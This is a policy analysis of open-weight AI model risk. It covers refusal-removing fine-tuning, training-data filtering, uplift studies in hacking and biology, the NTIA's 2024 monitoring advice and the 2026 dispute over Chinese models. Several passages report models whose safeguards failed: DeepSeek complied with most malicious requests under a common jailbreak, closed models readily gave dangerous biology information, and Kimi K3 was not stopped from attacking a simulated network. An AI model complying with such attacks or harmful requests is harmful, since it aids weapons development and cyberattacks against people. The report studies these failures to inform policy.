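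OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the tuned model fell short of the company's "High" risk level. In biology, that level means a model could give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI then released gpt-oss-120b.

This is a better test of an open release than Meta's because it covers what an attacker could turn the model into. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they may have overstated what gpt-oss added. They may also have understated what attackers with better tools or more data could achieve. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio's part in the testing provided some outside evidence.

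### Filtering the training data

A developer worried that fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering it from the training data. An attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which takes more work than training the model to comply. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues argued that such filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

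How well filtering training data works depends on how much the developer removes. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. The two did about equally well in biology, so halving the datasets had little effect. This is unsurprising, since a fact that appears in many documents will probably still be in the data after half of them are removed.

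In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights. The filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked the decision to growing fears that more autonomous AI could increase cyberattacks.

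The previous model had scored 33%. Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve, so a developer may be unable to remove much hacking ability without also making the model worse at programming. Filtering may work better in biology, where some of the most dangerous knowledge is specialised and most users never need it.

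### Results with newer models

The null results of 2024 no longer hold for the best models in hacking or computer-based biology tasks. It is less clear whether current models help novices in a real laboratory.

The change is clearest in autonomous hacking. In 2026, US and British government testers had Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Forkast reported that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The Llama 3 models had failed to break into even a single computer. The tests differ too much to compare scores directly, but Meta's 2024 description of Llama no longer fits open models in general.

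The most capable closed models from US companies still did much better, averaging 28.5 steps, though TechInformed noted that the testers had switched off those models' system-level safeguards for the comparison. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. Kapoor and colleagues based their low rating for software flaws on the assumption that defenders would keep access to better tools, and these results offer some support for it. But many defenders do not use the best closed models, and an attacker needs to find only one such defender.

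These tests measured models working alone. When people work with a model, their skill also affects the results. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that experts gave the AI more detailed technical instructions and got better results, while novices' poor instructions led to errors and failures.

In biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large uplift on computer-based work. Novices spent up to 13 hours on problems such as troubleshooting virology experiments. Those with access to several leading models of mid-2025 were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The exact multiple is uncertain because the groups were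 small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 doing the programming tasks, but even the low end of the interval is a substantial gain.

Zhang and colleagues used closed models, but their results are relevant to open models too because one of the closed models was o3, which the tuned gpt-oss model had matched on SecureBio's biology tests in August 2025. The closed models' safeguards offered little protection, since about 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting potentially dangerous information. If people can already get such information from closed models this easily, an open release adds less risk than it would if the closed models' safeguards worked.

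A trial in a physical laboratory gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

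Too few people finished for the trial to show much about the main outcome. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that AI helped somewhat.

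One explanation for the low success rate is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from experience rather than instructions. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026) found that this was only part of the problem. The paper reviewed the AI group's chats and notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. Of the 77 people, 60 got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

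Many participants had thus failed at a problem that a model could have solved on a computer, and the models had often given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that new trials could find more uplift. Other evidence makes that plausible. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models had improved most on difficult tasks thought relevant to real-world risks. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and several SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. However, only another trial can measure whether better advice leads to better laboratory work.

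Such trials are slow. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, though it thinks later trials could be faster. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, when the models it tested were already at least six months old.

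## The NTIA report: monitor, but do not restrict

The NTIA published its advice on 30 July 2024, when existing studies had found no significant uplift from language models. O'Brien (2024), in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, quoted the agency's head, Alan Davidson, who recalled "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier and called the new report "a more balanced view". The agency's main finding was that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate, which was a narrower finding than many headlines suggested.

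### Three conditions for a marginal risk

Executive Order 14110 had asked specifically about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, so the NTIA tried to isolate what was particular to them. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions, and it applied the same test to benefits:

1. The risk is greater when the weights are widely available than when the developer keeps them closed.
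2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition.
3. It comes from models that developers will release in future, over and above the open models already in circulation.

The third condition exists because nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on unreleased models. The agency added that this condition matters mainly for policies that would restrict release.

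The second condition excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, including those used for the best-documented harm. The NTIA acknowledged that people were already using open models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The image generators they used were far below the limit, and no open image generator exceeded it. The agency discussed these images anyway, and pointed out that restricting dual-use foundation models would not affect them.

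The limit also excluded Meta's Llama 3 8B, although it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and late evidence

On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, offered any uplift over information on the internet. This claim was firmer than the evidence allowed, since the studies of the time could have missed a modest effect. The agency was more cautious about future models, especially any trained on confidential or specially selected data, or better at multi-step reasoning. It also noted that designing a weapon may not be the hardest part, because someone still has to obtain the materials and produce the agent in a laboratory.

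The agency treated biological design tools separately. These AI models work with material such as proteins and DNA and can create new information, whereas language models mostly pass on what is already available. Few of the biological tools had reached 10 billion parameters, but the agency wanted officials to consider any sufficiently capable tool, whatever its size.

The NTIA called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. It expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and similar deception, and cited a case in which Llama 2 may have helped attackers collect login details. Hackers whose existing tools already worked might not switch to open models. Defenders could also benefit, for example by adapting an open model to detect threats.

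The report's analysis of these dangers did not cover Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released a week earlier. It relied on older models and on comments the agency had collected by March. One of its premises was that American open models were less powerful than closed ones, a gap the 405B had nearly closed.

The NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a dangerous open model might arrive only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. By then, it may be too late for the government to act on that evidence. The agency therefore proposed monitoring the best closed models, assuming that open ones would have similar abilities within months or years.

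### How small steps add up

The third condition can miss risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose attackers succeed in 10% of attempts with today's tools, and five developers then release open models in turn, each raising the success rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. If the government acts only when a release adds at least five points to the rate that existing open models allow, it never acts, even though attackers now succeed twice as often. If it instead measured from the original 10%, it would act at the third release, when the total increase reaches six points.

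The condition is still reasonable for a single decision. When the fifth developer is ready to publish, the first eight points cannot be undone, and blocking the release would prevent only two. But a rule adopted before the first release could have prevented all ten, and a government that judges each model against the last one never gets to consider such a rule.

The NTIA replies that existing unsafe models do not excuse new ones. That principle is sound, but it does not set the baseline from which officials should measure risk.

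### Three options and a plan

The agency weighed three policies, as the table shows.

| Policy | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the release of weights | Makes it harder for criminals to adapt models for weapons, and for rival states to build on American work | Slows research, including safety research; may drive talent abroad; achieves little if other countries keep publishing; may violate constitutional protection of speech |
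| Monitor and prepare to respond | Gives the government time to hire experts and choose narrower measures, while the public keeps the benefits | Costs the government and companies money; disclosures may expose trade secrets; done badly, it may not reduce risk |
| Accept or promote openness | Puts the least burden on developers; helps small businesses and academic researchers | Leaves the government less able to understand or reduce risks; could put new biological or hacking threats within reach of amateurs |

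The NTIA chose monitoring, but it also suggested subsidies for open models and wanted to keep the power to restrict some of them later.

Under the plan, the government would first collect evidence by doing its own research, funding outside work and encouraging audits of open and closed models, or requiring them where appropriate. It would also decide which models needed testing before their developers published the weights. For each risk, officials would keep a set of indicators, each with a threshold, and a list of possible responses.

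Next, officials would evaluate the evidence against those thresholds. They would also estimate the capability lag, which the agency called the "policymaking runway".

If a threshold was crossed, the government could limit access to certain models or respond in another way, such as controlling laboratory materials or improving email filters against phishing. The agency thought that restricting weights would burden developers heavily and should require significant evidence of risk.

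An appendix showed how this might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much education a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If it took a doctorate and materials from a heavily regulated supplier, they would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials from a specialist supplier that faced no legal restrictions, officials would consider limiting access to the models or the materials. The agency offered these thresholds only as an illustration.

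Indicators like these would help with the problem of small steps, because they track everything people can do rather than how much the latest model changed. But the NTIA also wrote that officials should consider acting once marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits, which reintroduces the moving baseline. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

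### Praise, and an unanswered request

Supporters of open models were mostly pleased with the report. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, called the recommendation to preserve openness "an important policy landmark". The Open Technology Institute, in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), praised the focus on marginal risk. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI, welcomed the advice and named Llama among the models that showed the value of open weights.

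A few supporters wanted the agency to go further. From the New World's *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be* complained that the agency had listed three approaches and, in typical government style, picked the middle one. It argued that the United States would lead in AI only if the best products on the world market were American, and that open models were critical to achieving this.

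Garcia also said that many arguments for restriction lacked concrete evidence. That is a fair account of half the finding. The other half, that the evidence could not rule restrictions out, got less attention, partly because of how the agency presented its recommendations. In a fact sheet issued the same day, the NTIA (2024) described them as "in support of" making powerful models' key components widely available.

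Before the report came out, safety groups had asked for firmer measures. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the government to improve predictions of when highly capable AI might arrive and to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The NTIA largely granted the first request and postponed the second until there was more evidence. The two sides disagreed less about the test results than about who should bear the burden of proof while those results were unclear. Seger's case for restraint supports putting more of that burden on developers of the most capable models, though not on every developer.

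### What became of the monitoring plan

When Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the NTIA's recommendations, which were only advice, lost the policy behind them.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, shifted the emphasis from monitoring open models to promoting them. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models, and assigned the NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. The shift was smaller than the change of president might suggest, since Trump's running mate, JD Vance, had publicly supported open-source AI before the election, as O'Brien noted in 2024.

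Some of the monitoring continued at a renamed institute. The NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, to test leading models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the action plan, CAISI is responsible for evaluating advanced models, including Chinese ones, for national security risks.

That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI later took part in the tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability.

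This was useful evidence, but the DeepSeek models were already public when CAISI tested them, which is the delay the NTIA had warned about. The action plan also didn't set thresholds at which a bad result would lead to restrictions. The government had kept part of the first step in the NTIA's plan, collecting evidence, but had not kept the plan's main purpose, which was to act on that evidence.

### A runway of three to seven months

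Estimates from 2026 suggest that the government has little time to use such evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) reached a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated a lag of about three months in overall ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

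These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Raschka used a general index of test scores, and an open model can be close to the leaders on average but further behind in hacking. He also included Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released a week after Epoch AI published its estimate. All comparisons with public closed models leave out stronger ones that companies have built but not released, so a government with early access to those could have somewhat more warning.

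Even seven months is a short time for a government, since the NTIA's own consultation and report took about nine. Officials could use those seven months only if they had their tests and legal powers ready before a worrying ability appeared in a closed model.

Raschka also estimated that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed leaders, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Restricting only American developers would therefore do little to delay the spread of new abilities, because a Chinese company would probably release an open model with them first. The NTIA gave this as one of its arguments against restriction in 2024, when American open models were ahead.

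### Kimi K3 and the dispute of 2026

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned the problem into a political dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) described a renewed effort in Washington to keep American companies from using Chinese models, and noted that a ban on files anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce.

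Officials also considered milder measures, including limits on government purchasing and public security warnings. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, which would have effectively barred Americans from using their technology without a licence.

The reasons for restriction had changed since 2024. The NTIA had mainly asked whether criminals or hostile states could misuse a model. Officials now also worried that American companies would come to depend on Chinese technology, and that Chinese developers had stolen from American ones. A White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build Kimi K3. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

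On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing restrictions. They granted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They wanted the law to target unlawful copying and leave ordinary distillation alone. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend.

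Many of the signatories stood to gain. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Anthropic, which did not sign, had the opposite interest. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that a ban on business use would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

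The testing proposal is close to what the NTIA had recommended in 2024, except that Amodei would make testing compulsory from the start. It also handles the problem of late evidence better than a ban on use, because the tests would come before release. The main difficulty is that American law cannot make a Chinese company submit a model for testing. Amodei accepted that the tests would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate out of self-interest on preventing biological weapons.

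By late November the government had not banned Chinese open models or added their developers to the Entity List over the dispute. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that it had instead acted to limit remote access to advanced American chips through new rules. These rules may slow the training of future models, but they don't affect weights that are already public.

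Congress was considering narrower bans. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a House bill that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A provision in the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by companies including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, or models substantially derived from them. Neither was law when Zhou wrote in October.

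In 2024 the NTIA hoped that American open models would draw other countries away from Chinese ones. By October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, and a US government website had used one from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations. The Trump administration's latest idea was to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). On 20 November it was still unclear whether the plan had enough support to become a rule.
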